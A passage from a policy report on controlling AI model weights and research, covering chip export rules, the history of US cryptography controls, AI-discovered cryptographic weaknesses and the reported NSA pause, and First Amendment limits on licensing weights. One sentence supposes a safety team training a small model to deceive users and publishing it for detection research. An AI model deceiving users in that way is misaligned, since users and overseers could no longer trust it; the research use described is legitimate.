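12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

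The rule's other main part affects chip design by regulating the factories that make the chips. Under an earlier regulation, a factory that receives an order for certain advanced chips from a designer without US approval must presume that the order is for restricted data-centre chips. The November rule gives the factory fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A Chinese engineer can still read and publish papers on chip design, but will find it harder to get an advanced chip made.

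### Which conditions carry over to AI

Open chip papers have been fairly safe because few readers can use them to make chips. In 2017, IBM, Samsung and another manufacturer publicly described a gate-all-around transistor design. Samsung did not begin commercial production with such transistors until 2022, and the two other leading manufacturers, TSMC and Intel, followed only around the end of 2025. All three had enormous budgets and could buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and China cannot buy them.

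The papers may still have helped rivals. The government never closed chip research for long enough to compare the results, and the Corson panel reported only that it had seen no documented loss. Know-how also moves with people. By early 2025, a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had reportedly built a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. The case supports the panel's emphasis on long experience over published papers, but it also shows that controls on machines can lose their effect.

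Using model weights takes far less skill than using a chip paper, because the engineers who trained the model have already done the difficult work. In the panel's terms, weights are closer to a finished product than to a recipe. Unlike a finished chip, however, a stolen set of weights can be copied a million times.

The need for equipment partly applies to model weights too. A model with 400 billion weights takes up 400 gigabytes if each weight is stored in one byte. Eight H100 chips have 640 gigabytes of memory, so a single server can run the model. A data centre could run about 95 copies for Chinese companies, on 760 chips, before it reached the threshold in the November rule, and each copy could serve many users. Training requires much more computation. At 40 per cent of their top speed, the same 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

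Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a rival country uses a stolen or published model, and can limit its training of new models even more. They would do little to stop a small group seeking a model's help with a virus or a cyberattack, because the group could rent or buy a single server. Chip controls are a reasonable argument for leaving weights open when the concern is national competition, but a weak one when the concern is misuse by a few people.

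Findings are more like chip papers, but the match is imperfect. A paper on a training method may leave out the data and settings that made it work, and its readers still need a lot of computing power to apply it. But AI researchers often publish code that another laboratory can run within minutes, while chipmaking depends on years of factory experience that can't be shared that way. Even without code, knowing that something is possible can be enough for others to follow. The Corson panel thought a technology's existence was probably the most important fact about it, and rivals began releasing their own reasoning models within a few months of OpenAI's o1.

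Chip policy therefore gives good support for keeping published interpretability research exempt and, if the government wants to control anything more, controlling secret training know-how. The existing exclusion already allows both. Chip policy gives much less guidance on open weights. Their nearest equivalent in the chip industry is probably a complete processor design that anyone can download, but that design is useless to someone who cannot get a factory to make the chip.

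## What the control of cryptography research suggests

Encryption software is more like model weights than a chip design is, because people can use it without a factory. Cryptography is the study of codes that keep messages secret and prove who sent them. Until the 1970s, most serious American work on it took place in secret at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The government then tried for more than twenty years to slow the spread of public research and software, and dropped most of its controls in 2000. In late 2026 the NSA reportedly tried again, after AI models found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

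### A letter, a secrecy order and two grants

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that others can tap. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA, which works because a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly but cannot easily recover them from the product. The NSA had regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, though it accepted that they had found it without classified material. Britain's codebreaking agency had worked out both ideas in secret between 1970 and 1974, so secrecy delayed their public discovery by only a few years.

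When the IEEE scheduled papers on the new methods for a 1977 symposium, a member named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn of possible prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to the Corson report. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. The symposium went ahead, although faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would back them legally. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

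The second case of 1977 involved an official secrecy order. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent in October. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the principles secret from everyone except federal agents, or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason or end date and did not explain how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests in the press, the government withdrew both orders in 1978.

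The Patent Office acted under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is separate from export law and still in force. An AI company that applied for a patent on a training method could therefore receive a secrecy order even if it intended to publish.

The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. In 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF) about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA thought the likely results would seriously harm national security if published, and suggested that both men seek NSA funding instead. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* compared the moment to when Los Alamos brought government controls to physics.

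The NSF funded both researchers anyway. Adleman had to show the agency any results that might need classification and wait up to sixty days before publishing them. MIT objected to the same wording for Rivest and negotiated a milder version, pointing out that it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to outside experts. Under the current section 734.8, a condition like Adleman's would probably keep the affected results outside the research exclusion until the review ended.

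### Voluntary review of papers

The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980, with NSF money, to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered requiring authors to submit all cryptography papers to the NSA. They rejected this partly because they lacked security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary, and partly because they thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

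In 1981, the group recommended a trial in which an author would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would promptly return it with any cuts or delays it proposed, explaining them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. An author who lost the appeal could still publish.

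Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research in cryptography from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step toward a compulsory one.

Wallerstein reported that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found security problems in two, both of which it resolved to everyone's satisfaction. The scheme therefore placed little burden on authors. It is much harder to tell whether it protected anything, because authors were free not to submit an alarming paper. The NSA worried most about a "blockbuster" paper that revealed a radical breakthrough and got past the review. It also disliked that journal reviewers could be reading a paper before the agency had finished with it.

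The scheme seems to have faded because the field outgrew it. Cryptographers began holding a large annual conference in 1981 and founded an international association the next year. More of the work came from companies and from other countries, whose researchers had little reason to consult an American agency. Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, wrote a paper describing two new ciphers. Xerox, a government contractor, submitted it to the NSA in 1989 and agreed to the agency's request not to publish it. But an outside reviewer had passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, and it has been public ever since.

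The disputes continued into the next decade. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) listed contract clauses on prepublication review, limits on contact with foreign visitors, and NSA review of conference material as sources of conflict between academic and government cryptographers.

Wallerstein pointed out that voluntary review had worked under unusual conditions. Only a few dozen people did the research, most of them knew one another, and they published fewer than a hundred papers a year. The NSA understood the papers because it used cryptography itself, and few of the papers caused it any difficulty.

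Voluntary review has a better chance of working for very capable open-weight models than for papers. Interpretability research is far too large and scattered for it, while only a handful of companies can train these models and the government already has people who test them. However, testing a model takes longer than reading a paper, and dangerous releases may not stay rare.

### Encryption as a munition

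In the early 1990s the government treated most strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department under the ITAR. Companies could get quick approval only for weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has

2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion possible values,

and every extra bit doubles the number that an attacker must try. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold Americans a version with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40. In 1995 a French student broke a message from the foreign version in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations.

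Years earlier, a contractor had predicted in a report for NTIA that civilian and national security demands for cryptography would increasingly clash. The contractor expected too little investment in basic research on secure systems, and growing losses for businesses that could have used such systems. The contractor also told NTIA that encrypted signatures would allow new kinds of electronic purchasing and contracts.

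The most serious challenge to the controls was Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email that Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released in 1991. Other people posted it on the internet, and people abroad were soon using it. In 1993 customs investigators began asking whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. A trial could have settled whether putting a program on a public network counts as an export, but prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or giving reasons.

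During the investigation, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which could leave the country freely. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. Under the EAR, a printed book of encryption source code is still outside the regulations, but the same code on a disk may be subject to them. Nobody could do this with a large model, because 400 billion weights would fill 80 million pages at 5,000 numbers to the page.

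In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, but he kept it under special rules and directed that the controls apply even when foreign companies sold comparable products. For two years, exporters could ship products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover a user's key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At the same speed, it could have found a 40-bit key in about three seconds.

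By January 2000, foreign companies were selling strong encryption, online shops depended on it, and three Americans, Karn, Bernstein and Junger, had challenged the controls in court on free speech grounds. That month the Commerce Department let companies export most retail encryption products of any strength after a single technical review. It also let people post encryption source code publicly without a review, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address.

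Many websites and browsers kept supporting the weak export versions so that old software would still work, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make modern programs use them. Americans who had never needed an export licence were among the people exposed.

### What the rules still require for published code

The EAR now restricts papers on encryption no more than papers on any other subject. Section 734.7(b), which keeps some published encryption items subject to the EAR, applies only to software. Anyone may therefore publish a description of a new cipher, or of a way to break an old one, without an EAR licence.

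Section 742.15(b) sets the conditions for source code. Publicly available encryption source code is outside the EAR, but if it uses "non-standard cryptography", the author must first email the code or its web address to BIS and to a coordinator at the NSA's headquarters. Non-standard cryptography means methods that no recognised standards body has approved and that nobody has otherwise published. The author need not wait for approval. An author who sent the address must write again if the address changes, but not each time the code changes. The compiled program is also exempt if its source code meets these conditions.

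Until March 2021, authors had to give notice for ordinary encryption code as well. BIS then dropped the requirement for standard methods, which most open-source projects use. A volunteer who adds a well-known cipher to a public messaging program no longer has to notify the government. If she invents a cipher and posts only the code, she has to send the email, and until she does, her code remains subject to the EAR.

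### Whether notice would suit open weights

A similar rule for open weights would require very little effort from developers, but the government would gain less from it than from the encryption rule. The NSA may need to read messages protected with an unfamiliar cipher, so a copy is useful to it even after publication. Officials can download an open model themselves, and they will usually have heard about an important release already. An email on the day of release would help mainly if it had to include facts missing from the files, such as how the developer tested the model and what the tests found.

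Advance notice would be more useful. If the government had thirty days with a model that was good at finding software flaws, it could look for flaws in important systems and get them fixed before attackers had the same model. But officials who found something alarming would want the power to stop the release, and if they had it, developers would in effect need the government's permission to publish. Without that power, a developer could release the model anyway, just as authors could still publish under the 1981 scheme.

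Any rule would also have to deal with the huge number of modified models that people post. BIS could borrow the idea behind the 2021 change and require notice only when a model can do something that no public model already does. This is sensible, but harder to test than whether a standards body has approved a cipher. BIS attempted the same comparison with the rising threshold in 4E091, but counted only training operations.

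BIS would have to create a new control-list entry for weights and amend section 734.7 so that published weights covered by the entry stayed subject to the EAR until the developer gave notice. Open-weight developers might object more to this change than to emailing the notice, since BIS could later add conditions. The conditions on encryption became lighter over two decades, but the regulations don't guarantee the same for AI.

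### Weaknesses that AI models found in 2026

The old disputes were mostly about people who wanted to publish better codes, while the new one is about breaking codes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use, and the company published both.

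Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing was good. The world is moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems meant to be hard even for a quantum computer. If AI can find faults in the replacements, it is better to learn about them before everyone switches.

On 30 November Anthropic published further results on lattices, the regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions or more that underlie much of post-quantum cryptography. Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, assessed the results in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She wrote that the new attack applies to certain lattices with extra structure and would take a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten deployed systems. It did not improve the known attacks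 by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026), the cryptographer Ben-Sasson agreed that there was no immediate threat but thought the breakthrough too important to dismiss.

Other findings stayed secret. On 2 December the NSA and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

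Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a pause in research.

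Evidence for the pause comes from press reports based on unnamed sources. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarised a New York Times report of 3 December that the NSA had asked both companies to stop and to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. On 6 December, two sources told Reuters that Google had also paused, and one said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirmed the request from his own reporting but found it unclear whether every company had complied.

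Reuters' sources also described proposed rules under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see significant findings first, and companies would limit what their customers could do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming government involvement on the record when he said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided it should determine how such work was done and who saw the results.

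None of this seems to have depended on export law. The control list covers technology for systems that defeat encryption, so a company could already need a licence to send a method it keeps secret abroad. An exception for encryption items would probably let it share the method with most of its foreign employees, however, and the EAR would not apply if it published the method in a paper. The NSA therefore had good reason to rely on cooperation, as it had in 1981, and it now had to persuade only a few companies that work closely with the government.

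The reported proposals go much further than the 1981 scheme, under which researchers chose their own subjects and showed the NSA a finished paper. A clearance requirement would determine who could do the research. Foreign staff would be the first to lose access, and one source told Reuters that the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and bar them from reading it. This danger would be greatest for researchers who joined a team working for the NSA, because there are limits on what the government can classify.

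### Withholding results or stopping research

Goldwasser thought companies should be careful about disclosing findings that threaten systems in use, because defenders need time to respond. But she opposed slowing the research, since nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She disclosed that she helped found a company that sells encryption products, though her argument follows a long tradition in the field of trusting a cipher only after many people have failed to break it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, which suggests that they had doubts about a pause even if they had agreed to one.

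The security expert Christopher Soghoian put the objection more strongly, telling Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The British codebreakers' experience supports him, but they also kept their lead for several years. A shorter lead could still be valuable here. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and the most critical ones sooner. Keeping an attack secret until important systems have moved would protect them, even if a rival found it the following year. (It would not protect messages that someone had already recorded and could decrypt later.)

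This justifies withholding results more clearly than it justifies stopping research. The best argument for a pause is that spies cannot steal a result that nobody has produced. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. The strength of this argument depends on how well the companies can protect their secrets and how soon others would find the same weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only ninety days behind American ones. Those figures are about AI in general, so they do not show that China was ninety days from the same discovery.

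A pause could also hinder safety testing. The companies found the weaknesses because they were checking what unreleased models could do, which makes the work a dangerous-capability evaluation. If they stopped testing, they might release a model without knowing that users could find new attacks with it.

The EAR do not reflect Goldwasser's distinction very well. A researcher can delay a paper and keep the exclusion unless the delay is a restriction accepted for national security reasons. BIS could fix this with a provision for temporary delays that give defenders time to repair a system. The same provision could cover evaluators who find a serious flaw in a model.

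### How far the comparison reaches

Supporters of open weights have good reason to cite the encryption controls, which weakened products, burdened American companies and failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners. But the controls were especially hard to defend because of three features of encryption that model weights only partly share.

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Criminals and foreign governments can use it too, and the NSA had good reason to want to read their messages, but a cipher does not help anyone make a weapon. An AI model can help its user defend a network or attack one. The comparison with cryptography is therefore strongest for models whose main dangerous ability is in cybersecurity, where wide access also helps defenders, and weakest for those that could help someone produce a biological virus.

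Encryption also spread abroad because it was easy to reproduce. A competent programmer could write a strong cipher from a few pages of published mathematics, so controlling the software but not the papers achieved little. Recreating a large model's weights from a paper, by contrast, takes enormous computing power. A control on weights could therefore delay foreigners more than the control on PGP did, as long as no comparable model was already available to download. Once posted online, though, weights are as hard to recall as PGP was.

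Finally, commerce needed strong encryption on both sides of a border. A shop in Ohio could not protect a French customer's card number unless the customer's browser had strong encryption too. An American AI company, however, can serve a French customer from its own computers without sending the weights abroad. Controls on weights would still hurt companies that want to adapt a model or keep their data at home, and those companies could turn to Chinese models instead. But the controls would not block all international trade in AI, so businesses might press the government less to drop them than they did with encryption controls in the 1990s.

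## Whether free speech law lets the government license the publication of weights

The government dropped most of its encryption controls in 2000, before any court had issued a final ruling on whether they violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A licence requirement for posting model weights would raise the same question. No court appears to have ruled on it. The closest decisions, on encryption code and files for printing guns, differ on when code counts as speech.

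### Why a licence is harder to defend than a punishment

A rule that requires government permission to publish is called a prior restraint. American courts presume that prior restraints on speech are unconstitutional, even when the government could punish the same publication afterwards.

Suppose Congress made it a crime to publish instructions that the author knows will help someone build a weapon. A chemist who thinks her paper is harmless could publish it, and a prosecutor who disagreed would have to prove to a jury what the paper contained and what she knew. If she needed a licence instead, she couldn't publish until an official approved the paper. The official would risk blame for approving a dangerous paper but would risk very little by refusing a harmless one, because nobody else would have read it.

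The presumption can be overcome. In 1931 the Supreme Court said the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them. The Court set rules for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must quickly either grant the licence or go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must rule promptly.

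Nobody can recall published weights, so supporters of licensing have a good reason to want the government to act before release. But the government would still need evidence that the particular model was dangerous. Requiring a licence for every model above a certain number of training operations would delay many harmless ones.

### The Justice Department's own doubts

In May 1978, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, responded to a question from President Carter's science adviser about the arms export rules. Its opinion, *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, concluded that requiring a licence for cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint because the rules had no meaningful safeguards. The opinion covered ideas that private scientists had developed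 without government support. It left room for a narrower system of review with precise guidelines and fair procedures.

In July 1981 the Office of Legal Counsel advised on a revision of the same rules. It said the government can require a licence for technical data that a company shares as part of an agreement to help a foreign firm acquire or use a technology. The office based this on *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), in which an American company had helped French firms make missile parts. It was much more doubtful about requiring a licence from someone who has no dealings with any foreign firm and only has reason to know that a listener might take the information abroad.

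BIS's predecessor was also revising the EAR at the time. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* found a considerable likelihood that courts would strike down the draft as too broad, and said it might also be too vague. It said the government could reach "a far broader range of conduct" by punishing disclosures afterwards than by requiring licenses for them.

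These opinions suggest that a control on closed weights, like the former ECCN 4E091, is fairly safe from a free speech challenge when it requires a licence for a private transfer to a foreign customer. Requiring a licence to post weights publicly is much closer to what the office rejected. But the office's opinions do not bind courts, and in the 1990s the government argued that they did not apply to software.

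### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and factory visits. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and in *United States v. Progressive* a federal judge ordered the magazine not to publish. He doubted that the article gave complete instructions for building a bomb but thought it could help another country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article could lead to nuclear war, which would be worse than wrongly taking away some of the magazine's freedom to publish.

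The order lasted about six months. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing much the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. As a result, no appeals court reviewed the order, and it does not bind other judges.

*Progressive* is still the best precedent for stopping publication of a hazardous evaluation result, such as working instructions for a weapon that a model produced. But it is a poor precedent for a general licence requirement, because the Atomic Energy Act expressly authorised court orders, the government had to persuade a judge, and the order covered only one article.

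### Encryption code on a disk and on a website

In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that printed the source code of several ciphers. The department said the book was free of controls. Karn then asked about a disk holding the same code, and the department classified it as a munition. The department said the First Amendment was not at issue because it controlled the disk for its ability "to encrypt communications" and not for any information it might contain. It dismissed the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions, saying they concerned technical data, not software.

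A federal judge ruled for the government in 1996. He assumed the code was speech but found that the rule targeted what the disk could do. The appeals court sent the case back after responsibility for encryption moved to the Commerce Department, and no court gave a final answer.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had more success challenging the requirement that he get an export licence to publish the source code for a cipher he had devised. In 1997 the District Court struck down Commerce's encryption rules as a prior restraint, partly because they treated encryption differently from other software. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in 1999 by two votes to one. It found that the rules gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedures. Commerce could refuse a licence whenever it thought an export might harm national security or foreign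 policy, had no deadline once it referred an application to the President, and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

The majority limited its ruling to source code as cryptographers use it, because cryptographers express ideas to one another in code and check one another's work by reading it. It gave no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was simply a tool, even if academics could also learn from it.

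The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion a few months later so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules first, and the rehearing never took place. The opinion is therefore not binding, although people often cite it as establishing that code is speech.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding, but only in the four states of the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show students how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read either. But because code also controls computers, the court applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the government must show that a rule serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech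 and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met the test.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, applied that test and ruled against a publisher who had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court presumed that both the program's source code and its object code could be speech between programmers, but upheld the law because it targeted the program's ability to unlock the discs.

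### Files that print a gun

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for 3D printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The State Department told the company to take them down because posting them might be an unlicensed arms export. The company sued. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the restriction during the lawsuit because it thought the danger to national security outweighed the harm to the company. It did not decide whether the restriction was constitutional. The department agreed in a 2018 settlement to let the company publish, but several states persuaded another court to block the settlement.

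When BIS took over regulation of firearm files in 2020, it added clause (c) to section 734.7. According to BIS's *15 CFR § 734.7* (2024), a posted file for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, stays subject to the EAR if it is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or similar machine. The clause covers these files because a machine can act on them directly, so it does not cover a book of drawings, even if a skilled machinist could work from it.

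BIS could adapt this wording for weights, which are similarly ready for a computer to load. But a Liberator file has essentially one use, while people use language models mostly for harmless tasks such as translating letters. A similar rule for weights would restrict far more lawful activity, so the government would find it harder to show that the rule went no further than necessary. The existence of clause (c) doesn't show that such a rule is constitutional either. An appeals court let BIS take over regulation of the files in 2021 without deciding whether its restrictions complied with the First Amendment.

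The most important recent ruling is the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). New Jersey had made it a crime in 2018 to distribute gun-printing code to anyone who is not a licensed manufacturer, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts. Three judges unanimously held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent. They rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music, reasoning that nobody plays a score just to make a machine do something. They also borrowed law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank may be an excellent way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a right to teach it that way.

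Judges must now consider what kind of code is at issue, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. The Third Circuit did not decide whether gun files pass this test. Defense Distributed had listed many kinds of file, including plain text about firearms law, without explaining what each one did or expressed, and had declined a chance to add those details. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection, as long as judges find their code expressive.

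In August 2026, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. The Third Circuit's test is binding only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands.

### Whether weights are speech

The boldest argument for protecting weights is that a language model consists of patterns in human expression. An article in Lawfare argues that this makes models "pure speech", so restrictions on them would face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, though it concedes that the point is contestable. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies instead on the public's right to receive information and developers' right to exercise editorial control, but it is mainly about what models write. Courts have not settled whether that output is speech, either. In 2025,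 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

The cases better support the narrower argument that researchers post weights partly to communicate with other researchers, much as cryptographers publish code. *Corley* helps this argument because the court presumed that even object code can be speech between programmers.

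The opposite view is that weights are part of a machine. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights serve mainly as instructions for a computer. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) adds that no human writes the weights or can read them, so they fail a Supreme Court test that asks whether someone intended to convey a particular message and whether the audience would probably understand it.

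That test is weaker than it sounds, because the Court said in 1995 that speech, such as an abstract painting, does not need a clear message to be protected. Interpretability researchers can also now read small parts of some models. But being able to study an object does not make it somebody's speech, just as being able to read a virus's genome does not make the genome speech.

Under present law, whether the government can license the publication of weights probably depends on the release. A safety team might train a small model to deceive users and post it with a paper on how to detect the deception. The team made the model to show other researchers something, and those researchers will use it to check the team's results. Both facts are good evidence of expression under the Third Circuit's test. A company that posts a large commercial model for businesses to run has a weaker claim, even if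 some researchers also study it.

Courts could avoid much of this argument by assuming that weights are partly speech and asking what the rule targets, as the judges did in *Karn* and *Corley*. Salib and colleagues think a safety law would receive lighter review, and survive it, if it restricted weights only because of the dangerous things a model can do. Salib's *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) similarly treats AI systems as tools for speaking, which get some protection but less than speech itself.

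This is the most persuasive of the three positions, but it is easier to apply to some dangers than to others. A model that breaks into a computer network by itself performs an action, as the DVD program did. When a model explains how to grow a virus, the harm comes through words that a person reads and follows. If the government restricts the weights because of the information in those words, the rule looks more like a restriction on content. A judge might still uphold it, since courts have allowed some limits on speech that materially helps terrorists, but the government could not defend the rule simply by saying that it regulates a machine.

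### Why a research paper has a stronger claim

In 1991 the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher of a book about wild mushrooms was not liable to two readers who had relied on it, eaten a poisonous mushroom and needed liver transplants. The court distinguished the book from an aeronautical chart, a technical tool that pilots use like a compass. The Third Circuit used the same distinction when it discussed code.

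Like the mushroom book, a paper on interpretability or evaluation is meant to tell people something. Readers have to understand the paper before they can act on it, but someone can use a weights file without understanding it. A licence requirement for such papers would therefore face the full presumption against prior restraint, whereas the government could first argue that weights are not speech.

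Free speech law protects the materials that accompany a paper less securely than the paper itself. Source code for running an experiment has good protection under *Junger*. A trained interpretability tool containing billions of numbers raises the same doubts as weights. A transcript in which a model gives working instructions for a weapon is clearly speech, since it is ordinary text, but it is also the material for which the government could most plausibly prove the kind of grave danger that persuaded the judge in *Progressive*.

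Free speech law affects how far BIS could narrow the fundamental research exclusion. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 letter describes section 734.7 as broadly reflecting First Amendment values of free access to information. BIS could amend its publication rules to cover papers, but the Constitution would probably still protect much of what the exclusion protects now.

### Licensing with safeguards

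Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible, because a court that considered weights speech could strike down a regime that treated them only as a machine.

*Freedman* and *Bernstein* indicate that strong protections would require the government to decide on a licence by a deadline, publish its reasons for any refusal, and promptly prove its case for that refusal in court. A court might demand less if it considered the rule content-neutral. In 2002, the Supreme Court did not require all of the *Freedman* procedures for permits to hold events in a Chicago park, but it still expected clear standards and effective court review.

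Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic would fail even this easier test. Commerce sent it confidentially and without warning, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce gave no published standard that Anthropic could meet to get a licence. Under the ordinary EAR procedure, it can take ninety days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, much as it could under the rules in *Bernstein*. The 2018 export statute also limits review in court. Commerce published no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" it later exempted. The EFF, which represented Bernstein in the 1990s, calls export controls "especially suspect" when the government imposes them without clear and fair standards.

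The letter was not a prior restraint on publishing weights, however, because Anthropic had no plan to publish them. A free speech challenge would have to concern the models' answers. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, argued that these were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from controls imposed under the main sanctions statute. But Commerce relied on the export statute, which has no such exemption. The constitutional problem would be clearer if Commerce sent a similar letter to a developer that was about to publish its weights.

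Under Vagle's approach, the dispute over Fable's safeguards could have gone before a judge. Commerce would have had to show that the reported technique was dangerous and that restricting Fable would help. The government could have presented secret evidence privately, as it did in *Progressive*.

Officials who discover an urgent danger may not have time to prepare a case. A statute could allow a short hold on release, perhaps two weeks, which would end unless a judge extended it. A hold that short would be a small burden on an open-weight developer.

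The administration has not followed this approach so far. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) described its arrangements with developers as a de facto licensing system and noted in October that the administration had still not published the framework, so it was unclear which models were covered. A developer cannot tell whether it meets a standard it is not allowed to read, and a judge would have trouble checking whether officials applied it fairly.

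## What controls would keep from rivals and what they would cost safety research

Even if the courts allowed a licence requirement for weights, it would be worthwhile only if it denied rivals or criminals something they could not soon get elsewhere. It could also stop some people from working on AI safety, including foreign staff at American companies and researchers abroad.

### How far open models trail the best closed ones

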